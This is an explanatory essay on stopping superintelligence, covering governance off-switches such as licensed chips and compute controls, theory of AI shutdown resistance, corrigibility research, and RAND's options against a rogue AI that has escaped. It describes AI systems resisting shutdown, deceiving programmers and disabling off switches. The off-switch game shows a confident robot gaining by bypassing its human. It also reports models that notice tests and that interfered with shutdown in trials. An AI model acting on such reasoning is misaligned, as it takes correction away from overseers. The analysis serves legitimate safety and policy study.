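# Stopping Superintelligence by Governance When It Cannot Be Controlled Technically

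## Two ways to stop a dangerous AI system

People can stop a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system by switching it off while it runs or by preventing others from building it. For most machines, such as a factory saw with a stop button, an off switch is enough. Some AI researchers think an off switch will fail on a machine much more capable than its operators. If they are right, the only option left is to prevent people from building such a machine, which is a problem of law and diplomacy rather than engineering.

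A superintelligence is an AI system substantially more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some definitions are stricter. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in November 2025 that he meant AI smarter than the smartest humans at every mental task, according to the official transcript, the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025). Experts do not agree that any existing system is superintelligent. Antoine Guilmain, a technology lawyer who testified beside Bourgon, said he could not define the word, and he questioned a moratorium on something nobody can define. His objection matters much more for the second way of stopping than for the first, because a legislature must define what it prohibits, while an operator can press a button without a definition.

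Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. A technical off-switch is a property of an AI system, or a device attached to it, that lets people stop it reliably even when stopping conflicts with its goals. An institutional off-switch is governments' legal, organisational and technical capacity to detect and stop dangerous AI development. A government can have this capacity without ever using it, as with emergency powers.

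### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Making one requires chips, data and algorithms, which developers combine in a long computation called training. People can intervene at each of these points, but the chances of success vary widely.

The chips are specialised processors, and developers run them by the thousand in data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons why governments find computing power the easiest ingredient of AI to control. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can refuse to supply the chips, and anyone with access to the records can count the operations. The supply chain is also narrow, and Ansari notes that three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, dominated the manufacture of advanced logic chips in 2023.

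Data, meaning the text, images, code and other records a model learns from, is hard to control because many people and organizations hold copies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) catalogues several dozen possible interventions, none of which targets data. Algorithms, meaning the model's design and training procedure, are hardly easier to control, because employees who leave a laboratory can take ideas with them. The options the paper lists for algorithms are intrusive: banning lines of research, monitoring researchers' computers, and tracking where key people work. But even governments that control only chips cannot ignore algorithms, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips.

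During training, the chips pass data through a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's output slightly. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. No programmer writes the finished behaviour line by line. Bourgon told the committee that developers grow these systems and have little insight into what goes on inside them. After the main run, developers usually train the model further to make it follow instructions or to improve a particular skill. This fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the computation of the first run, Ansari reports, and is far harder for a regulator to notice.

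A finished model is a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run it, and once the developer publishes it, nobody can recall it. Users can also get more capability from the same file by giving it more computing time for each answer. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat the capacities to restrict training, later fine-tuning and use as separate. Limits on training come too late for a dangerous model that already exists. They add that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures and might be impossible. This is the practical case for controlling chips, and it doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence.

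### From Wiener's warning to an off switch for states

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised concerns about whether people could switch machines off in a lecture in December 1959. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), rejects the popular belief that people must always be able to intervene in a machine's operation because they made it. It cites programs that learned to play draughts and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

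Wiener argued that people may in principle come to understand anything a machine does, but perhaps long after the machine has finished. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signals from them about where his limbs are. The power to intervene is useless without the information to guide it, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want, a challenge researchers now call the alignment problem.

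In these passages, the obstacles to stopping the machine are its speed and people's ignorance. Elsewhere in the article, Wiener compares intelligent machines to a clever slave who ends up dominating his master, but whether a superintelligent system would resist shutdown is a separate question with its own theory. In the bottle factory example, the machine doesn't have to resist for the owner to fail to stop it in time. The owner had a working switch but no reason to press it until it was too late, and a government could end up in the same position.

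MIRI's governance researchers used the phrase "off switch" for a way to stop AI through governance. The institute had spent most of its history on technical alignment before it turned to policy. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it aimed for a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development. It also made what it called a less dramatic request, that governments and AI laboratories install an "off-switch" so that they could shut everything down if they later decided to. In a footnote, MIRI explained that this meant international controls on computing power, strong enough to halt dangerous development, and streamlined procedures for using them.

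Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expanded the footnote into a research programme. Their Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, for decades if necessary. They name the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as candidates for that authority. They distinguish the Off Switch from a Halt, a global moratorium that would last until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. The Off Switch could have several settings that differ in how long they last and which activities they cover, and a first version might work only inside the United States.

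According to the House of Commons of Canada transcript, Bourgon told the committee that by an off-switch he meant a capability to impose fairly strenuous restrictions on the development, deployment and diffusion of very powerful general systems, should the political will exist. Acknowledging that "branding is hard," he said it would not shut down all AI development. He conceded that the political will does not currently exist, and that the world cannot yet verify or enforce such an agreement. He had already told members that they could keep self-driving cars, present-day chatbots and AI tools for drug discovery.

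Building the capacity to halt AI without committing to use it is politically attractive, because someone who thinks a halt would be a mistake today might still want the option. Barnett and Scher say that wanting it should be uncontroversial, but that seems too hopeful. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the measures would significantly expand international governmental authority over AI, and governments and companies will weigh that drawback even if no halt is ever ordered. The Off Switch also has no full design yet, only a list of desired features and some engineering. Barnett and Scher write that current plans for it lack a concrete goal, and their open questions include who should control it, what the chain of command would be and how many false alarms the world should tolerate.

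### Switches in chips and data centres

Some off-switches that look technical are mostly institutional. The clearest case is a shutdown mechanism inside the AI chip. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, compared it to the feature that lets owners remotely disable a stolen phone.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. It scatters thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, across each chip, and each one controls a simple operation that the chip cannot do without. The block works in steps:

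1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance stands at zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever holds the authority to approve use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit and, if the signature is genuine, adds to its allowance.
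5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

The chip thus stops by default. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. Ten thousand blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would take up only roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Having so many blocks also makes tampering harder, since an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic around them.

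Petrie's list of adversaries runs from a secret billion-dollar project to a nation state, but it does not include an AI system running on the chips. The design therefore shows how an authority might keep people from using chips without permission, which is an institutional off-switch built into hardware, but it gives much less evidence that anyone could stop a superintelligence already running. Petrie does not settle who would authorise the chips' use, but suggests domestic regulators or the parties to an international agreement. Several of the remaining weaknesses involve this authoriser. A thief who stole the signing keys could license any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie also recommends licences that last for days so that a network failure does not stop legitimate work, but a chip could then keep running for days after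 the authoriser decided to stop it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar scheme as a controllable pause button. A chip's users would have fixed computing budgets that they must renew, and a national regulator or treaty body would again have to set the quotas and issue the licences. Ansari rates both embedded off-switches and remote disablement as still needing research and development, which on his scale means they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. He thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because whoever could turn off the world's AI chips would have leverage over every country that depends on them.

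The politics so far support his view. Nvidia publicly opposed kill switches in August 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes the company's resistance to a fear of losing foreign customers' trust. Even the American lawmakers who want to track exported chips have avoided the idea. Their Chip Security Act would require companies to verify where advanced chips are, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch.

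An operator can shut down a data centre by cutting its main and backup power, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that outsiders could confirm the shutdown from the site's power draw or perhaps from thermal images. Cutting the power also stops everything else in the building, which is a reason to house AI chips separately. Barnett and colleagues call shutdown relatively straightforward as long as the AI system stays inside data centres. If it had spread to personal computers, they are unsure that anyone could stop it, and the last resorts they propose studying include shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

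Shutting a system down is therefore simple, but getting an authorised person to do it in time is hard. The campaign group ControlAI argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that an engineer who notices a serious fault in another company's system might need hours or days to reach someone able to shut it down. The group proposes procedures to address this, including a drill every six months in which all advanced AI services go offline for five minutes. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, recommends chip switches and shutdown protocols by analogy with nuclear reactors, which engineers design for rapid shutdown. But a footnote acknowledges that these measures plainly do not solve the problem alone, because the world may get no warning or may respond badly to one.

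### Why the timing matters in late 2026

Superintelligence may arrive before governments have the hardware to stop it. In April 2026 MIRI's *Summary* judged that humans appear close to building AI better than human experts in every domain. MIRI campaigns for a halt, so a sceptic may discount its forecast. Guilmain told the Canadian committee that superintelligence will not arrive overnight, and Bourgon himself allowed that a missing advance could put it ten years off. Other evidence does not depend on a forecast. Ansari reports that the computation behind frontier training runs has doubled about every six months. Bourgon testified that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes a good test result weaker evidence of safety. In 2026, incidents with AI agents led companies to pause some of their own work. Ansari cites estimates that the hardware mechanisms would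 take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough of the world's chips contained them. On those estimates, a programme that began now would deliver a widespread chip switch between about 2032 and 2034. If superintelligence is further away than that, governments have time to build the switch and argue about its use afterwards. If it is closer, they would have to rely on cruder tools that already exist, such as export controls, inspections and control of the power supply.

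## Whether a superintelligent system could be switched off

The case for stopping AI through governance depends on the claim that a superintelligence would have no technical off-switch. People who say this may mean that nobody could ever build one, that nobody will build one in time, or that someone may build one but nobody could be confident that it works. These claims call for different policies. If a switch is impossible, only a permanent ban on superintelligence would be safe. If a switch is possible but won't be ready in time, a pause would be enough. If nobody could be confident that the switch works, development would have to wait for a convincing way to check it, and nobody knows how long that would take.

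### What computability theory rules out

The best-known argument that control is impossible in principle comes from the theory of computation. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) models a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. The paper calls the machine containable if some control procedure blocks R whenever it would harm humans and lets it run otherwise. Such a procedure needs a subroutine, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly determines whether running R on D harms humans.

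The proof that nobody can write this subroutine relies on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no single procedure can take any program and any input and decide whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any program T and input I, and ask whether T finishes.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something that harms people.
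3. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. A working Harm subroutine, applied to HaltHarm, would therefore reveal whether T finishes.
5. No procedure can do that for every T, so no Harm subroutine can be right about every program.

The proof is sound but narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program, including programs written to defeat it. It does not show that any particular program is impossible to check. Nobody has a method for deciding whether every program finishes, but anyone can see that a program that counts to ten and stops will finish. Engineers can write a restricted kind of program that is checkable, and their checker can reject whatever it fails to verify. That checker would block many harmless programs, so it would not meet the paper's definition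 of containment, but it would keep people safe. An off-switch needs even less, because an operator can cut a machine's power without predicting what the machine would have done.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, works for highly restricted classes of programs, and that engineers use it in applications such as train scheduling. They deny that it would help with superintelligence, because a machine able to tackle epidemics, poverty or climate change would need an unrestricted programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. This is a plausible judgement about engineering, but the theorem does not prove it. They also concede that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that a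 phone app will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, which shifts the argument from whether control is possible to whether anyone could be sure of it.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the control problem has no solution and that people can make AI safer but never fully safe. The second claim is hard to deny, but it is also true of aircraft and medicines. A switch that failed once in a million attempts would not be fully safe, but it would still be worth having. Aircraft are an imperfect comparison, though, because investigators learn from each crash, while people might not get a second attempt at shutting down a superintelligence.

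### Why a machine might resist shutdown

Turing suggested in a 1951 radio lecture that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the lecture and sets out the later debate about whether this would work. Some commentators argued that an AI system would have no reason to resist unless someone programmed it to preserve itself. The standard answer, which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had already given in 2008, is that self-preservation is an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps achieve other goals. Even a machine that is indifferent to its own survival cannot finish its task once it is off. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

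The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point. His instrumental convergence thesis is that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, help with a wide range of final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds two gaps between this thesis and the conclusion that people could not stop a machine before it caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. First, a machine may have many goals, and one of them could be respect for people's wishes, which could outweigh the value of staying on. Second, the machine would have to resist shutdown in exactly those situations where carrying on leads to catastrophe, and a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals it might have. To close these gaps, someone has to show that the machine would give human welfare little or no weight, which the general argument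 about instrumental goals does not show.

Some researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with theorems. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that training fixes how a machine behaves in situations it has met but leaves its values in new situations completely open. They take any set of values that favours shutdown in a new situation and swap the value of being off with the value of some state that the machine could keep returning to. If the machine cares enough about the distant future, the swapped values favour staying on, and by assumption they are just as likely as the original ones. When there are many such states, resistance becomes very likely. Thorstad objects that real systems generalise from one situation to another, so a model trained not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises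 a related objection to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which is that knowing what a machine would do under most rearrangements of its values tells people little about what it will do with the values it has.

These objections succeed against the theorems, so it is not mathematically certain that a system would resist being switched off. They leave open whether training reliably produces machines that comply when doing so would hinder their goals. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on shutdown testing, notes that current models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism in some tests to finish a task. Thorstad replies that the most thorough study involved no significant harm and that clearer instructions removed the behaviour.

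### The off-switch game

Designers might give a machine a reason to accept shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study how to do this in a simple game between a human and a robot. The robot's objective is whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action and has three options: act at once and bypass the human, announce the action and wait while she decides whether to press the off switch, or switch itself off. Being off is worth 0.

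Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits for a human who never errs, she allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting is worth more because the robot learns from her decision whether the action is good. If she presses the switch, the action would have been bad for her, so a robot that aims at her good does better by stopping.

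If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, she lets a good action through with probability 1 − e, which adds 6 × (1 − e), and a bad one through with probability e, which subtracts 4e. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which is more than the 2 from bypassing her only if e is below 0.4. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 1, so the robot does better by bypassing her.

The same calculation works for other levels of confidence. If the robot assigns probability p to the action being good, and p is at least one half, then acting yields 20p − 10 and waiting yields 10p − 10e. Waiting is better only if the human's error rate, e, is smaller than 1 − p, the rate at which the robot would err by trusting its own judgement.

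| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an errorless human | Human error rate below which waiting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | none |

If the robot is certain that the action is good, waiting for a human who never errs is only as good as acting, and any chance that she will err makes bypassing her better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that when a robot is certain about what the human wants, waiting is optimal only if she is perfectly rational. In their model, the human errs mostly when little is at stake rather than at a flat rate, but the trade-off is the same.

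Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. A superintelligence might be in the same position with adults. As it learned more about what people want, it would grow more confident, while they would keep making mistakes at about the same rate. Designers could keep it uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a fine balance between too much certainty, which weakens the robot's incentive to defer, and too much uncertainty, which makes it inefficient.

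Later versions of the game drop some of its simplifications. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) assumes a human of limited rationality and proves that the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. It proves that the robot may then have a reason to disable the switch even when the human is perfectly rational, because she will sometimes stop an action that the robot, having seen more, knows to be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her wishes. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

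Thorstad draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same research. He argues that an emphatic request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so a machine that cares about the outcome should become more willing to stop. He compares the machine to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds in the street but drops it when told to. But the comparison assumes that the machine has some regard for what people want, just as the off-switch game assumes a robot that already aims at the human's good. Developers who could reliably get an AI system to pursue a human's goals would have much less need for an off switch, but *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls this a difficult open problem.

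### Indifference and incomplete preferences

Other researchers try to design AI systems that are corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating people, even if their goals are wrong. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets five requirements for a machine with a shutdown button. The machine should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

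The obvious design rewards the machine for ordinary work until someone presses a shutdown button, and for shutting down after that. Suppose the machine expects a reward of 100 from its work. If shutting down earns 20, a press reduces its reward by 80, so it has a reason to deceive the programmers or block the button. If shutting down earns 500, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful that alarms the programmers. Soares and colleagues prove that a low enough shutdown reward gives the machine a reason to prevent the press, and a high enough one gives it a reason to cause the press. They argue that adding penalties for deception does not repair the design, because the machine still gains by finding a form of deception the penalties do not cover.

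Utility indifference, a technique from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, sets the shutdown reward equal to what the machine would have earned by carrying on, here 100. The machine then gains nothing by influencing the button or by keeping it in working order. It has no reason to mend a frayed cable to the button, or to make sure that it has received the right command. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to repair such faults or at least report them. They concluded that no proposal had yet met all their requirements and called the problem "wide-open".

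*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a reason for the difficulty. It proves that no machine that maximises a single running total of reward can meet all five requirements across a whole class of environments. In these environments, the machine can either switch off, which earns zero forever after, or tamper with its reward so that it earns a high constant. Like the theorem about containment, this result covers a class of cases. It does not rule out designs that do something other than maximise one total.

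The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that would neither resist shutdown nor seek it. He starts from a theorem, which Thorstad sets out, about an agent that can influence its own shutdown button. Under six assumptions, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. A safe agent must therefore have no preference between the two. Indifference is a fragile way to achieve this, because any small bonus to one outcome would make the agent prefer it. Thornley instead suggests incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. For example, someone who cannot rank a career in music against a career in medicine does not start preferring medicine when the salary rises by a dollar. Thornley's agent prefers more achievement to less when comparing lifetimes of the same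 length, but it does not rank lifetimes of different lengths, so it has no reason to give anything up for extra time.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in 2026, in experiments that Thorstad describes. They trained agents to collect coins in small grid games, with a button that made the game last longer. They scored each agent on neutrality, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices over the possible game lengths. With two lengths, an agent that picks each length half the time scores 1, and an agent that always picks the same one scores 0. They also scored usefulness, the share of the available coins the agent collects given the length it picked. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

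Thorstad argues that these scores hide a loss of performance. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 100, a neutral agent still picks each half the time and averages about 50, while an ordinary agent picks the long game and collects 100. Both get full marks for usefulness, because the score compares each agent only with the best play for the same length. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and shows that it can grow without limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score departs from the everyday meaning of usefulness. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that Thornley's approach does not ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. Success in a grid game also does not prove that training would produce the same preferences in a large model that can plan around its operators.

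*Corrigibility Transformation* describes another candidate, a way of converting any goal into a version that accepts shutdown. It claims to meet four of the five requirements, with an extension for the one about successors. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, so that a system which acquired dangerous abilities would trigger its own shutdown. They argue that they can answer the worry that such a system would manipulate people into pressing the button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two main approaches and adds utilities in which some values outrank any amount of others. The field has made progress since 2015, and AI systems may speed it up.

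The weakness of all these proposals is that they describe goals and preferences that developers cannot write directly into a frontier model. A proof that some goal is corrigible helps only if the developer can show that the trained system has that goal. Watching the system's behavior may not show this, because, as Soares and colleagues warn, a system with the wrong goal could act as its programmers intended until it was powerful enough to avoid correction.

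### Stopping a system that has escaped

If the system does not accept shutdown, people can still cut its power while it stays in known data centres. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines the much worse case of a system that has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. The paper considers three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice.

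The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 detonations, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The attack could cripple the power grids that people need to respond, and other nuclear states might mistake it for a first strike.

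Governments could also try to shut down the internet. One method is to make the largest network providers withdraw the routing information that directs traffic, but most of these providers are probably outside the United States. Another is to disable the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are headquartered in the United States. But local copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. At best these measures would contain the system, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

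The remaining measure is to send other software after the rogue system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin" that would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the system needs, and a hunter-killer AI that would find and delete it. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures, partly because a hunter-killer could use whole data centres, but he calls them highly speculative. The hunter-killer would have to be strong enough to defeat the rogue system and still obey its operators. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible, so a government that released a hunter-killer might then have a second powerful AI system it could not control.

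Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not offer an effective solution, so prevention is imperative and governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. The study is preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, which Vermeer says would probably be better when the targets are known. It is strong evidence against relying on stopping a system after it has spread worldwide, but not evidence that people could never stop one earlier. Even then, they would need to know what they were dealing with. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants playing senior American officials faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying who or what was behind it emerged as a key need.

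The evidence does not support the claim that an off-switch is impossible in principle. The computability theorem does not apply to systems that engineers design to be checked, and several corrigibility proposals meet at least some of the formal requirements. The forecast that no switch will be ready in time is reasonable, given more than a decade of work without an accepted solution, but it depends on when superintelligence arrives and how fast the research progresses. The best-supported claim is that nobody today could be confident that a switch would work on a superintelligence. Thorstad's objections weaken the case that such a machine would resist being switched off, but they give an operator no way to confirm that a particular machine would not. To gain that confidence, researchers would need a dependable way to read a trained system's goals, or tests that the system could not distinguish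 from real use.

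## The argument from missing control to restraint

Because nobody has an off-switch they could trust on a superintelligence, several groups conclude that nobody should build one yet. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People might be unable to stop a superintelligence once it exists.
2. The loss could be irreversible.
3. Nobody can be sure that another safeguard will be ready in time.
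4. People can still stop the development of superintelligence beforehand.
5. Restraint is therefore the main hope.

The conclusion does not quite follow. In the third premise, supporters of the argument set aside other safeguards because nobody can guarantee them, but nobody can guarantee restraint either, and the fourth premise is only that people can stop, not that they will. Supporters also leave out what people lose by waiting. To reach the conclusion, they must show that restraint is more likely to work than the alternatives, or makes the alternatives more likely to work, and that its benefits outweigh those losses.

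Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest version of this argument. They think a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote, "Shut it all down." MIRI's governance researchers also expect disaster by default, but they argue that much less certainty would be enough to justify restraint. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

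In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) adds the premise that people can get nearly everything they want from AI with systems below the superhuman level, and can decide together later whether to build superhuman ones. He wants an indefinite limit on the computation used to train any one neural network and on the speed at which it runs. His answer to whether anyone should exceed these limits is "Not now, perhaps not ever."

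In 2026, Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argued in the online magazine Persuasion for an international ban on superintelligence because no technical way to control it is in sight. He added that a technical solution would not be enough by itself, because even if one scientist found one, another company or country could still build superintelligence without using it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

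Bostrom gave a more general form of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thought humanity had not yet drawn one because of luck rather than caution. Nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to make, but physics might have allowed anyone to build a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

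Bostrom hypothesised that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he called its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have little ability to stop individuals before they act, the world has little ability to solve global coordination problems, and at least a few people would use almost any destructive power they could get. He thought that a general ability to survive "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them, would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. He acknowledged that both could help a tyrant.

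The case for restraint on superintelligence is narrower than Bostrom's argument, because it concerns one specific technology and rests on the claim that people can recognise the danger before building it. It also depends less on malicious actors. One of Bostrom's categories covers technologies with a hidden danger, whose inventors cause a disaster by accident. On MIRI's view, superintelligence belongs in this category, so governments would have to restrain well-meaning developers as well as terrorists and aggressors.

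### MIRI's four paths

Barnett and Scher argue for restraint by ruling out the alternatives. They describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rate each for its risk of four kinds of catastrophe. One of these is lock-in, where the world gets stuck in a harmful order, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Path | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
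| Off Switch and Halt | Governments build the capacity to stop dangerous AI and then use it together | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies make most of the decisions, much as they do now | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states hold AI back by threatening to disrupt each other's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

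A national project would have to stay ahead of China, avoid war, align the system it built, turn that system into a decisive advantage and then avoid abusing it. Barnett and Scher assume that a rushed superintelligence would probably be misaligned, so it would matter little which country won the race. They think the light-touch path cannot last, because governments will step in once AI becomes important to their armies and economies. Companies on that path would also race one another and fail to protect their models from foreign spies. Deterrence by sabotage depends on rivals being able to see and disrupt each other's projects. In April 2026, MIRI again concluded that a global halt is the only sufficient response.

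The ratings are judgements with no probabilities behind them, and they favour the halt by assuming that it works. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but governments can only choose to attempt a halt, and the danger rating leaves out the risk that the attempt fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of losing control is 5% under a working halt and 40% on the light-touch path, and that an attempted halt has a 25% chance of holding and otherwise reverts to light-touch. The attempt then carries a risk of 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 40, or about 31%, which is better than 40% but still not low. If failed attempts also made matters worse, for instance by driving development into secret military projects, the advantage would shrink, and in this example it would disappear once the risk after a failed attempt exceeded about 52%.

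The list is also incomplete, so ruling out three paths does not establish the fourth. Barnett and Scher call the four scenarios illustrative and expect a mixture. Scher and colleagues mention strict licensing and a joint global project as further proposals. Barnett and Scher discuss a joint project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, mainly as a possible step after a halt. Governments could also agree to pace development, or a country other than the United States could launch the national project.

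A simpler division would cover every case. Either someone builds a superintelligence before anyone has good reason to think it safe, or nobody does. The second outcome could include a licensing system or a joint project, provided it actually held back development until there was good reason to think the system safe. This division makes the argument by elimination work, but the argument then supports restraint in general, not a halt in particular. It also needs the four premises to show that building a superintelligence without such reason is too dangerous.

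### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI behind the first premise. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Better methods can appear quickly, but companies and public bodies must then build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators, which takes decades. They also distinguish capability from power. A system that performs a task very well still cannot change much in the world without access to money, machines or computer networks. People can limit that access with familiar tools, such as narrow permissions, monitoring and automatic circuit breakers. On this view, people would not have to stop an all-powerful machine, because they would not have given a machine that much power.

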